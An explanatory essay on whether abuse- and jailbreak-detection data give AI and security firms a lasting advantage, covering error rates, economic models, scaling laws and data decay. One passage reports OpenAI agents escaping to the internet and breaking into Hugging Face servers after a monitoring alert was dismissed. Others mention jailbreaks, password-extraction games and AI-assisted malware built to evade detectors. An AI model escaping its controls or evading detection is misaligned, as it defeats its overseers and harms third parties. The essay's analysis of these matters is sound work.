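# Do safety and abuse-detection data give a lasting advantage or diminishing returns?

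## What detection data are and how a detector is judged

Detection data are the records of attacks, misuse, failures and harmless use that a company uses to build or test a detector. A detector is a model or rule that flags a request, account, file or action as harmful. Companies that run AI models and online platforms collect these records as they operate, and a company with more users usually sees more abuse. It might therefore build better detectors than its rivals and keep that lead for years. But it might also find that extra records soon add little and that old ones go out of date. Some people conclude instead that the records do most good when companies share them.

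AI companies have a direct interest in the answer because they are harmed both when a detector misses abuse and when it blocks legitimate use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced both problems in the summer of 2026. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, had prompted US export controls on the company's models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the two models returned at the start of July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Five weeks later, the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). For firms that sell safety tools, the question is whether a newcomer without a large customer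 base can compete. Regulators have to decide whether to make companies pool their records, and whether to worry about the companies that hold the most.

### The records and who holds them

The most familiar kind of record is a labelled prompt, which is the text of a request with a label saying whether it was judged harmful or harmless. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how long anthrax spores survive in soil, and a reviewer who sees that the rest of the conversation is about cattle labels the request harmless. Model developers hold most of these records because the prompts arrive on their servers. Researchers have to rely on public collections of real conversations, such as ToxicChat and WildChat, which Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used to test jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*.

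A single prompt is often not enough to identify abuse, so developers also record what an account does over time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns a customer organisation whose requests repeatedly score high, and cuts off access if they continue, usually after seven days. Anthropic mapped the behaviour of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 onto MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing database of attackers' techniques. It included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Nobody outside the firm that runs the accounts sees this material in full. Online platforms hold similar data, which are hard to use on other platforms. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, note that most tools for detecting scams are custom to each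 platform.

Indicators are concrete traces of an attacker, such as an internet address, a domain or a file fingerprint. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a domain name that imitated the French national police and fronted a shop for stolen payment cards. Security vendors, which sell antivirus and network protection, hold large collections of indicators and send new ones to customers as updates. Because protection depends on these updates, a Russian espionage group in the same report wrote malware that froze the updates on the victim's machine.

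To detect an image that somebody has already identified as illegal, a platform only has to compute its perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image, and compare it with a list. Platforms already share much of this data. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children acts as a clearing house for hashes of child abuse images. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, does the same for extremist material, and Kelley and colleagues put its database at over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024. OpenAI (2025) likewise uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. Matching can only find images that are on the list, however. Of the reports that Anthropic sent to the National Center in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash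 matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material.

Incident reports describe failures after the fact. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. The AI Incident Database and two similar public repositories, AIAAIC and AVID, collect submissions from volunteers, while an OECD monitor launched in 2023 gathers media reports. Wei and Heim find that the volunteer databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that they do not have industry's support.

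Near misses seem especially likely to stay inside a company, since there may be no victim to complain and no story for a journalist to find. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes an example, based on a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. That spring, an internal OpenAI team saw AI agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Until the report came out, only OpenAI held the early warnings as detection data, and it had not yet recognised their value.

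### From a suspicious request to a retrained detector

To detect a request such as one for a program that reads saved passwords out of a web browser, a chatbot's operator has to screen every request automatically, so the computing power each check uses matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced it. A first check, which needs very little computing power because it reuses the model's own internal activity, runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier that needs more. This arrangement uses roughly a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier design, which ran the second classifier on everything.

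If the request looks suspicious, it may go to a person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read a flagged conversation in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a more detailed review or can be dismissed. The need for context makes this slow. A thief might ask for the password program in the same words as a security tester whom a company has hired to attack its own network. OpenAI adds that some risks only become clear across a long conversation or several conversations, so the evidence for a correct label may not exist on the day the request arrives. Sometimes a company has to act before it has a label. Under controls that OpenAI adopted for its internal systems in August 2026, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false positive, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach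 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If they don't, the flagged process halts, even if nobody has determined whether the alert was correct.

The label can still change if a banned user appeals. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which suggests that a fair number of "harmful" labels were wrong. Harmful requests labeled harmless are harder to find, because an attacker who evades detection has no reason to complain. Such a request may keep its wrong label in the archive, and the next detector will then be trained on it.

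Finally, engineers add the new records to the training set, retrain the detector, test it on records they held back and release it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page outlines the same loop, from detection and investigation through bans to better classifiers. Testing matters because an update aimed at one attack can weaken detection of others, which a test on that attack alone would miss. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector that compares each new prompt with a bank of 1,600 labelled ones. On Llama-3, a small open model from Meta, it caught 0.2% of one family of jailbreaks. When the researchers replaced 200 prompts in the bank with examples in the style of that family, detection rose to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, the same change made detection worse for the target family as well.

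### Error rates and what they cost

A detector makes two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses:

- false positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases
- false negative rate = harmful cases missed ÷ all harmful cases

Most detectors score each request, and the operator picks a threshold above which a request counts as harmful. With a given detector, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Better data or a better design can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

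An invented example shows why the false positive rate tends to matter most. Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99.7% of those, so on average it misses less than one. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, and only about one flag in a hundred is a real attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one flag in eleven is real. If each review takes five minutes, total review time falls from about 840 hours to about 92. The detector's overall accuracy rises only from 99.0% to 99.9%, but the time saved might justify collecting many more records.

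Real systems operate in this range. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system would have refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate. The team's own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is smaller than the first two figures suggest.

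An operator also needs records to measure its error rates. An engineer who tested two detectors on 1,000 known attacks would see about three misses from one that catches 99.7% of attacks and about ten from one that catches 99%. At the invented rate of 100 attacks per million requests, it would take ten million requests to collect those 1,000 attacks. A service with a million requests a day would receive that many in ten days, and one with 10,000 a day would need nearly three years. Hired testers can shorten the wait. Cunningham and colleagues measured some of their detectors on about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had produced.

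Records of harmless use matter as much, and they have to resemble real use. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. The detector with the bank of labelled prompts had a false positive rate between 11.6% and 27.2% on these prompts, depending on the model it was guarding. Sample size did not explain the gap, since an equally small sample of real users' prompts gave a better threshold. This is some evidence that a company with live traffic has useful data that a laboratory with a public dataset lacks, though a modest amount of that traffic may be enough for setting thresholds.

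Published scores can hide all of this. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Llama-3, the detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for the jailbreak family it almost entirely missed. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, none of the detectors in the study that read a model's internal activity caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families. All of those attacks were public, and none had been tuned to evade the detectors. The 99.7% in the invented example is generous compared with these results.

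### Amounts of data and kinds of advantage

The stock of detection data is the archive a company already holds, and the flow is the rate at which new records arrive. The two can be far apart. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the following six months, so most of its records of banned accounts from that year were less than six months old by the end of it. (Bans also cover breaches such as use from unsupported regions, so this is only a rough guide to the flow of attacks.)

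Drift is change over time in attacks or ordinary use that makes older data less relevant. Researchers have measured it for jailbreaks. The faster the drift, the more a company depends on its flow of new data.

Coverage is the share of all attacks that a given defender can see. It is hard for a company to measure its own coverage, because the total includes attacks it never sees. Coverage has been estimated for wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Wei and Heim cite a study that put the share reaching the US regulator's reporting systems at 91%, with at least ten other sources supplementing the main one.

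"Advantage" is a less precise word than any of these terms. It can mean that one company's detector makes fewer errors than its rivals' on the same traffic. It can also mean that a defender finds and blocks new attack methods faster than attackers can invent them. Or it can mean market power, the ability to charge more or keep competitors out because customers have no comparable alternative.

A company can have one of these without the others. The Russian group in Anthropic's threat report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. A vendor might sell the best detector and still be behind an opponent like that. A platform's scam detector may beat every rival's on the platform's own accounts but be of little use to other companies' customers. Such a detector makes the platform safer without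 giving it much power over the market for safety tools. A mediocre detector can dominate a market if it is bundled with a product that customers already need.

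## The case that detection data give a lasting lead

People who expect detection data to give a lasting lead usually argue that more users yield more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. CrowdStrike, a US company whose software detects break-ins on its customers' computers, makes this argument to investors. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators, it writes that more data make its platform more intelligent and benefit customers more, "creating a powerful network effect that increases the overall value we provide". CrowdStrike has a financial interest in making this claim, since investors will pay more for a lead that rivals can't copy. As evidence, it cites the trillions of security events it processes each week, which shows how much data the detector receives but not how much the data improve it.

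### The loop for a detector

A vendor with more customers tends to see a new attack sooner. Suppose an attacker tries a new method on one company after another, without checking which vendor protects each of them. A vendor that covers 30% of companies will on average see the method by the third or fourth attempt, while one that covers 1% will on average see it at the hundredth. If the larger vendor can update its detector for all its customers at once, most of them get protection before the attacker reaches them. CrowdStrike's product works roughly this way, with a small program on each machine that sends data to a central system, which blocks threats across the whole customer base.

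More attacks also mean more labels, and some of these are unusually good. CrowdStrike sells incident response, in which its staff investigate break-ins, and a service that monitors customers' alerts. It uses the results to label and validate its data. A vendor that only sells software may never find out whether an alert was real.

A larger customer base also gives the detector more kinds of harmless behaviour to learn to ignore. CrowdStrike attributes its low false-positive rate to its volume of data combined with human expertise. It would be useful to know how much each contributes, because a rival can hire experts more easily than acquire the data.

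Finally, to complete the loop, the better detector has to attract customers. False alarms cost buyers money, so they have a reason to choose a vendor that reduces them, if they can tell which detector is better. This seems to me the least certain step, because a buyer never sees most of the attacks that a detector misses and may choose on price or reputation instead.

### When the leader keeps winning

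Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, turned the loop into a model of two firms, an incumbent and an entrant, that compete on price over an unlimited number of periods. (The *RAND Journal of Economics* published Hagiu and Wright's revised version in 2023.) Each firm's product has this value to a customer:

- value = s + f(N)

Here s is the standalone value, or what the product is worth without any customer data. N is the number of past periods in which the firm served the market, and the learning function f(N) is the extra value gained from that experience. f(N) rises with N up to a threshold, after which more data add nothing. For a vendor of jailbreak detection, s would include the value of a detector trained on public datasets, and f(N) would be the value added by learning from its own customers' traffic. Customers in the model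 are identical, so the firm with the better combination of value and price gets all of them.

A firm that wins one period has more data in the next, so its product improves or at least stays as good. The loser gets no customers and therefore no data, so its product stays the same. Both firms foresee this and may sell below cost to win, each giving up at most the difference between the future profits it expects if it wins and if it loses. In equilibrium, whichever firm wins the first period also wins every later one.

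It is different if both firms have already learned all they can. The entrant then wins if and only if

- s(entrant) + maximum learning(entrant) ≥ s(incumbent) + maximum learning(incumbent)

If the two firms can learn the same amount, the learning terms cancel and the firm with the better standalone product wins. A larger archive therefore doesn't help against a rival that has also reached its threshold.

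Before that point, each firm in effect competes with its standalone value plus a weighted average of the learning value it would have in this and every later period if it kept winning, with later periods counting for less. The size of the incumbent's lead depends heavily on how long extra data keep adding value. Suppose that each year of serving the market adds $1 to what a customer will pay, up to $4, and that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If the incumbent has served the market for four years, a new entrant can still take it with a standalone product worth about 90 cents more, although it would have to charge at least $3 less than the incumbent in the first year. If learning instead continues for twenty years, and the incumbent has had all twenty, the entrant needs a standalone advantage of about $12.

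An entrant with a better algorithm and less data can therefore win. Suppose its algorithm adds $1.50 of value with each year of customers, again for four years, while the incumbent's added $1. The entrant would take the market even if its standalone product were worth 60 cents less than the incumbent's. But it has to bear the early losses. If both firms valued next year's dollar at only 50 cents, the same entrant would need a standalone product worth about $2.60 more than the incumbent's.

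All this assumes across-user learning, in which one customer's data improve the product for every customer. For example, a vendor might find a new jailbreak in one customer's traffic and block it for all of them. In within-user learning, data improve the product only for the customer who supplied them. A detector might learn that one bank's staff move large files at the end of every month, and stop flagging those transfers. Hagiu and Wright find that the condition for winning is the same in both cases, but that the winner earns more from across-user learning. Under within-user learning, customers lose these improvements if they later leave the vendor, so they demand a lower price before they commit.

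Detectors plausibly learn in both ways, and Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, consider a lead built on both the easiest to defend. The combination gives each buyer a reason to choose the product that other buyers will choose, so an incumbent that everyone expects to stay on top can win even when customers would be better off if they all moved to the entrant.

### Why the market might tip

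Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a stronger conclusion. In their model, user data lower the cost of innovation. Two firms take turns to invest in quality, and a firm that wants to raise its quality by x pays:

- cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

D is the firm's market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data matter. The second term is zero for a firm that had the whole market and largest for one that had no customers. The leader can therefore improve its product more cheaply, which wins it more customers and makes the next improvement cheaper still. For almost any initial gap in quality, the market eventually tips, meaning one firm comes to dominate it. With the values from Prüfer and Schottmüller's illustration, α = 0.4 and γ = 1, their formula implies that both firms can keep customers throughout 20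 periods from at most 16% of the possible starting gaps, and throughout 40 periods from less than 3%.

Prüfer and Schottmüller assume, for simplicity, that the cost depends only on the previous period's market share. This assumption gives supporters of a lasting lead an answer to the objection that old attack records go stale. Even if every record expired after one period, the leader would still receive most of the new ones, so its lead would come from the flow of data and would not require old records to stay valuable.

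However, the improvements have to last. Prüfer and Schottmüller can prove that the market still tips when quality decays, if the decay is slow enough. At the values above, a product has to keep at least about 90.5% of its quality from one period to the next. At the most favourable values the model allows, the requirement falls to about 41%. For a detector, the obvious cause of decay is that attackers abandon the methods it recognises.

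A better algorithm helps an entrant less in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model than in Hagiu and Wright's. If the entrant's technology only matches the incumbent's, it needs more than half the market immediately after its first investment. It can start with a smaller share, but only if its technology is substantially better. Hiring the incumbent's engineers doesn't solve the problem, because the user data stay with the incumbent. Much of the difference arises because Prüfer and Schottmüller hold prices fixed, so an entrant can't gain market share by charging less. That assumption probably fits a safety filter that comes free with a chatbot better than it fits security software sold under a negotiated contract.

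Prüfer and Schottmüller also argue that a leader can use data from one market to enter another. CrowdStrike collects data once and reuses them across 33 products, which now include protection for AI systems. This fits the argument, though the number of products doesn't prove that the older data improve the newer detectors.

A lasting lead may not be good for safety. Once one firm dominates the market, the trailing firm stops investing because the leader could match any improvement at lower cost, so the leader has little reason to invest either. If quality decays over time, the leader keeps investing, but only a little.

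The model is also difficult to apply to detectors because it has no upper limit on quality, while a detector can't do better than catching every attack without a false alarm. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit the weaker firm could catch up. Supporters of a lasting lead can reply that no real detector is close to that limit, and that data are hardest to get for the errors that remain.

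### Rare attacks and private records

Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about edge cases, or rare situations. Their example is Mobileye, which makes collision-warning systems for cars. A moderate amount of driving data might give such a system 90% accuracy, but reaching 99% or 99.99% would take far more. Lives depend on the added accuracy, so it is worth a great deal to buyers.

Serious abuse may be so rare that smaller services see few examples. If one request in 100 million is a genuine attempt to get help with a biological weapon, a service with a million requests a day would receive one about every hundred days, and hired testers may not imitate such attempts well. The service would be at a greater disadvantage to a larger one if a detector needed a minimum number of examples to learn anything useful. Hagiu and Wright show that the advantage then depends on how far each firm is from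 its own minimum, so an entrant whose algorithm needs fewer examples could still be ahead. The argument also assumes that extra examples of rare attacks improve detection, which is an empirical question.

Outsiders also cannot see many of the records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Social media companies could see the scammers' advertisements, and victims could see the messages. OpenAI could see the scammers use ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. In isolated cases, users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI could also see requests for daily reports that estimated how much money the scammers could extract from each victim.

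In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI writes that every operation it disrupts "enables us to refine our defenses". OpenAI also has an interest in making this claim, because it benefits from looking vigilant. A description of a banned account doesn't measure how much the next detector improved. Unlike CrowdStrike, OpenAI presents the learning as a reason to share its findings, not as a lead over competitors.

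Even a company with exclusive records may see only part of an attack. In the 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that attackers may use different AI models at different stages.

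Security vendors have different data. On an earnings call in March 2026, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said, "We generate real-time data that no one else has" (Constellation Research, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). He added that CrowdStrike had long been doing what frontier AI labs cannot do. He was answering questions about competition from AI companies, so he had a strong motive to stress the difference. OpenAI could say much the same about its records of scammers' prompts. Several companies could each have unique data without any of them leading in detection overall.

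Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in many countries, so a start-up can't simply collect them to train a detector. Other material, such as detailed requests about weapons, may be too dangerous to publish. Harmless traffic is also hard to obtain because it contains people's medical questions, legal problems and company secrets. An outsider might therefore gather a good collection of attacks and still have no realistic way to measure false alarms, the problem that Tehabsim and colleagues met with curated instructions.

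But privacy concerns can also stop the leader from keeping the data. Anthropic had required customers of its most capable models to let it retain their data, and businesses with sensitive information objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company began to back away from the requirement in September. Anthropic's support page *Covered models* describes a temporary arrangement under which eligible customers can have zero data retention. Real-time classifiers still check all their traffic, but Anthropic stores and reviews less of it. If a classifier misses an attack on such an account, there may be no record for a reviewer to label later, so a company with a great deal of traffic can learn less from it than the feedback-loop argument implies.

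### What has to be true

Hagiu and Wright conclude that customer data create a strong competitive position only if the value they add is high, lasting and proprietary, if there are few substitutes, and if rivals can't easily copy the resulting improvements. For detection data to have high value, buyers must care more about better detection than about factors such as price or compatibility with their existing software. For that value to last, extra data must keep improving the detector beyond the modest amount a rival could collect. Smart thermostats don't meet this condition because they learn a household's preferences quickly, and Nest, which made the first one, now has strong competitors.

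The lead will last only if the company learns from new records faster than attackers make its existing knowledge obsolete. The company also needs its customers' permission to keep enough of those records.

For some kinds of detector, a lead is hard to keep because competitors can get similar data. Hagiu and Wright note that dozens of spam filter companies compete and that they can acquire user data fairly cheaply. They also discuss VAAK, a Tokyo start-up that acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software that spots shoplifters. Other start-ups can get similar footage, so VAAK's prospects depend on how much it learns from each additional shop.

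Jailbreak data may have substitutes as well. Lakera, which makes tools to protect AI systems, runs Gandalf, a public online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Lakera could collect those attacks without first winning a large share of the market. When the security company Check Point announced that it was buying Lakera, it advertised more than 80 million "adversarial patterns" from Gandalf and claimed detection rates above 98% and false positives below 0.5%. Check Point was promoting its purchase, so it had an interest in making the data look valuable. The lasting-lead view holds only if detectors can learn things from records of real abuse that they can't learn from volunteers playing a game.

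Finally, the lead will last only if rivals learn much less from testing the detector than they would from the original records. A detector that runs on its owner's servers is harder to copy than a visible product feature, but a rival can still send it requests and see which ones it blocks.

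## The case that the lead flattens and expires

Critics of the lasting-lead view make two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that extra records add less and less, so a rival with far fewer of them can build a detector that is nearly as good. The second is that old records lose relevance, so a newcomer only has to collect recent ones. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a list of fingerprints of illegal images might stay useful for decades even though each new entry adds very little. Records of a fast-changing scam might be very useful for a week but of almost no use a month later.

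A company that wants to catch up can make do with less data if returns diminish. If data expire, it can instead wait for the leader's archive to lose its value, but it still needs a supply of new records.

### Why extra records add less

Researchers usually describe the returns to data with an error curve:

- error = floor + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of training examples, and a is a constant that depends on the problem and the method. The floor is the error that remains however many examples the developer collects. The other term, the reducible error, shrinks as n grows, and the exponent b determines how quickly.

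Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition by training models on larger and larger parts of datasets. The measured exponents were between about 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most theoretical work had predicted 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the data cuts the reducible error by about 19%. Halving that error takes about ten times as much data at 0.3 and roughly 20,000 times as much at 0.07.

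Suppose a detector trained on 10,000 examples has a reducible error of 8%, which falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.3 as examples are added. The reducible error is about 4% with 100,000 examples, 2% with a million, and 1% with ten million. The first 90,000 extra examples lower the error by about four percentage points, while the last nine million lower it by about one.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better model designs lowered the whole curve but didn't change the exponent. In the example, a method that halves the reducible error at every amount of data would make up for having only a tenth of the leader's examples. But the curve only applies once a developer has enough data. With very few examples, a model does little better than guessing, and a newcomer could be in that position with the rarest attacks.

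None of those models was a detector. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the curve for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They built six datasets of up to a million labelled examples each, on subjects that included jailbreaks and sycophancy, and trained probes on 20 models. They defined error as 1 − AUROC, so a probe that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 0. For the type of probe that Cunningham and colleagues designed at Anthropic, the results fit this formula:

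- error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × h ÷ (h + n)

Here n is the number of labels, and h is the number of labels needed to move a probe halfway from guessing to its floor. For judging whether a factual statement was true, h was 8,200 for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and 240 for the largest.

This curve flattens much sooner than those Hestness and colleagues measured. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the formula implies that increasing the number of labels from 2,400 to 24,000 lowers the error from about 0.10 to 0.06. A further increase to 240,000 would lower it by only about 0.004.

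The error depended heavily on the size of the underlying model. With a million labels, it was 0.18 on the smallest model and 0.056 on the largest, so a rival with a better model could beat a company with a much bigger archive. With a larger model, a company can also need fewer labels. Wu and Wei predicted that a probe would need 14,900 labels to reach an error of 0.13 on a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 7,230 on one with 14 billion.

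These results support the claim of diminishing returns, but may overstate it. A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at low false positive rates, as in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. A company might therefore see its AUROC level off while more data were still reducing the errors that harm it most. The probes were also tested on a fixed test set, not against attackers trying to evade them.

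### Cheaper substitutes and rising costs

Wu and Wei got their labels without a large customer base. For several of the datasets, they took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had Anthropic's Claude rewrite each one as a real person might type it. Claude also wrote a harmless version of each request, keeping as many of the same words as possible. For example, it paired a request about printing passable banknotes at home with one about stage money.

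Artificially generated examples like these are called synthetic data. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) summarises an argument by Gal and Lynskey that synthetic data weaken the first-mover advantage, because a rival can use them to enlarge a collection that is too small. The rival probably still needs some real records. The article also cites a finding that models trained only on synthetic data deteriorate, and that mixing in real data can prevent this. Wu and Wei tested their probes on examples made the same way as the training data, so their results don't show how well such probes would detect real attackers' requests.

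In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Casado and Lauten (2019) add that useful data tend to become more expensive as a collection grows. A moat is a lasting barrier against competitors. A company collects the common cases first. Later batches overlap more with what it already has, so it must search longer and pay more for each example that teaches the model something new.

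The main example is a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Customers often asked simple questions such as "Where is my package?", but many other questions came up only once. After the collected data covered about 40% of questions, adding more gave no further advantage.

Whether detection works the same way depends on how much rare attacks have in common. If they differ from each other as much as those one-off questions do, data on past attacks won't help much in detecting the next one. If they share features that a detector can learn, the company that sees the most of them could keep improving its detection for a long time, as supporters of a lasting lead expect.

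Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it gains when newcomers beat incumbents. But in the essay it also warns founders not to rely on their own data for protection, which does not flatter the companies in its portfolio. The evidence is thin either way, consisting mostly of the chatbot graph and a few hand-picked cases. In one of them, an unnamed start-up with only a handful of engineers used synthetic data to beat two huge incumbents.

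Casado and Lauten also allow for exceptions. Credit-reporting companies such as Equifax and Experian have dominated their markets for decades with data that few others can get. For some products, a small gain in accuracy may decide whether anyone uses them, as with a cancer test that is 85% accurate instead of 80%. A security vendor could plausibly claim that both exceptions apply to its data.

### Increasing returns early, diminishing returns later

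Diminishing returns and the feedback loop can coexist, because each can dominate at a different stage. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2022), each firm tries to predict the best way to make its product, and a more accurate prediction results in a better product. The best method keeps changing, and every sale gives the firm a little more information about it.

They measure a firm's stock of knowledge by the precision of its predictions, so that:

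- expected squared error = 1 ÷ stock of knowledge + unlearnable randomness

If each record adds one unit of knowledge, going from one unit to two removes half of the learnable error. Going from 100 to 101 removes about 1% of an error that is already a hundredth of its starting size. Error can't fall below zero, so the total gain has a limit. Unlearnable randomness can stop the firm's improvement well before that limit. For example, if a thief and a security tester send identical requests, a detector can't tell them apart from the requests alone.

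While data are scarce, the loop can be strong enough to produce increasing returns. A new firm's knowledge may then follow an S-shaped path, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In some versions of the model, though, returns diminish from the start. Diminishing returns always dominate once data are abundant.

Incumbents still have some advantage while a newcomer has little data. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, a single newcomer enters a market where good products are already plentiful and prices are low. It has little reason to produce much, so it collects little data and may stay small for a long time. If its product is bad enough without data, it must make a loss before it can make a profit. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its first 17 quarters as a public company. A newcomer may therefore struggle to pay for its first million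 records even if the leader's latest million add very little. Buying data from other firms lets a newcomer grow faster.

The model's long-run limit on returns applies when a firm uses data to improve an existing process, such as when it uses jailbreak records to make its current detector slightly better. Growth can continue if the firm uses data for research that leads to new technology. For example, a researcher might notice something in the same records that leads to a new kind of detector.

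### Why old records lose value

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms also lose knowledge as the best method shifts away from what their old data describe. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020), in *Time and the Value of Data*, prove the stronger result that when the world has changed, even an unlimited amount of old data can be worth only a limited amount of fresh data.

Suppose 20% of last year's attacks used a certain trick, and 40% of this year's do. A company that estimates this year's share from an unlimited archive of last year's attacks will be wrong by 20 percentage points, and more records from last year won't reduce that error. A newcomer that examines six random attacks from this year will also have a typical error of about 20 points, so the unlimited archive is about as useful as six fresh records for estimating how common the trick is.

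The general proof follows the same steps. A model that trains on unlimited old data learns the old pattern perfectly, and its error on today's data is:

- error = unavoidable error + mismatch between the old and new patterns

The mismatch is above zero whenever the pattern has changed, and it doesn't depend on the amount of old data. A model trained on fresh data doesn't have this mismatch, only the error from a small sample, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. At some finite size, the fresh sample therefore does as well as an unlimited archive of old data.

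Valavi and colleagues conclude that a large archive does little to keep competitors out of a fast-changing market. This seems right when the change is large, but after a small change the archive can still be worth more fresh records than a newcomer can collect, even though its value is limited. If the share of attacks using the trick had risen only from 38% to 40%, the old archive would be worth about 600 fresh records, compared with 60,000 if the share had risen from 39.8%.

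To measure this loss, the team trained copies of a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next word in Reddit posts and comments. They tested each model on text from later periods and calculated how much text from those periods would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100MB of text was as useful for training as 50MB of current text.

Subjects vary widely around that average. In a follow-up, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) estimated half-lives for individual Reddit forums: about three years for world news, 4.6 for politics, 13 for technology and more than 100 for history. The data covered only 2012 to 2018, so the history figure is a long extrapolation. The decline was also not always smooth. Political discussions from 2012 lost most of their value around 2015, as the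 next presidential election approached, and a company that had relied on the earlier trend would have had little warning.

Abuse data are likely to go out of date faster than Reddit comments, because attackers change their methods to avoid detection, whereas Reddit users weren't trying to make their comments hard to predict. When a detector starts to block a type of phishing page, for example, the people behind it have a strong reason to redesign the page. The records that train the best detectors may therefore go out of date fastest, because those detectors give attackers the most reason to change.

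However, a record that looks obsolete can still be useful. Attackers may avoid an old method only because detectors still recognise it, and they could return to it if a company deleted the relevant records. Replacing old examples with new ones can also weaken detection of other attacks, as Tehabsim and colleagues found. A half-life based on how closely old records match current attacks would not account for this protection.

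Valavi and colleagues show that adding old data to a training set can even make a model less accurate, because the loss of relevance outweighs the gain in size. A company can avoid this by giving older records less weight, but the right weights change as the dataset grows, and the researchers suggest that deleting old data may be more practical.

### A head start with a six-month half-life

Another invented example combines diminishing returns with decay. An established company has collected detection data at a steady rate for many years. Each record loses half its value every six months, and the reducible error is inversely proportional to the amount of useful data raised to the power 0.3. The company's useful stock has levelled off at the equivalent of about 8.7 months of fresh records, because old records lose value as fast as new ones add it.

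A newcomer now enters with no archive. After t months, its useful stock as a share of what it will eventually have is:

- share = 1 − 2^(−t/6)

If a newcomer collects records as fast as the established company, this is also the size of its useful stock as a share of the established company's. The table compares the reducible error of two possible newcomers with that of the established company.

| Months since entry | Share of eventual useful stock | Reducible error with the same flow | Reducible error with a tenth of the flow |
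|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.94 times the rival's | 3.9 times |
| 6 | 50% | 1.23 times | 2.5 times |
| 12 | 75% | 1.09 times | 2.2 times |
| 24 | 94% | 1.02 times | 2.0 times |

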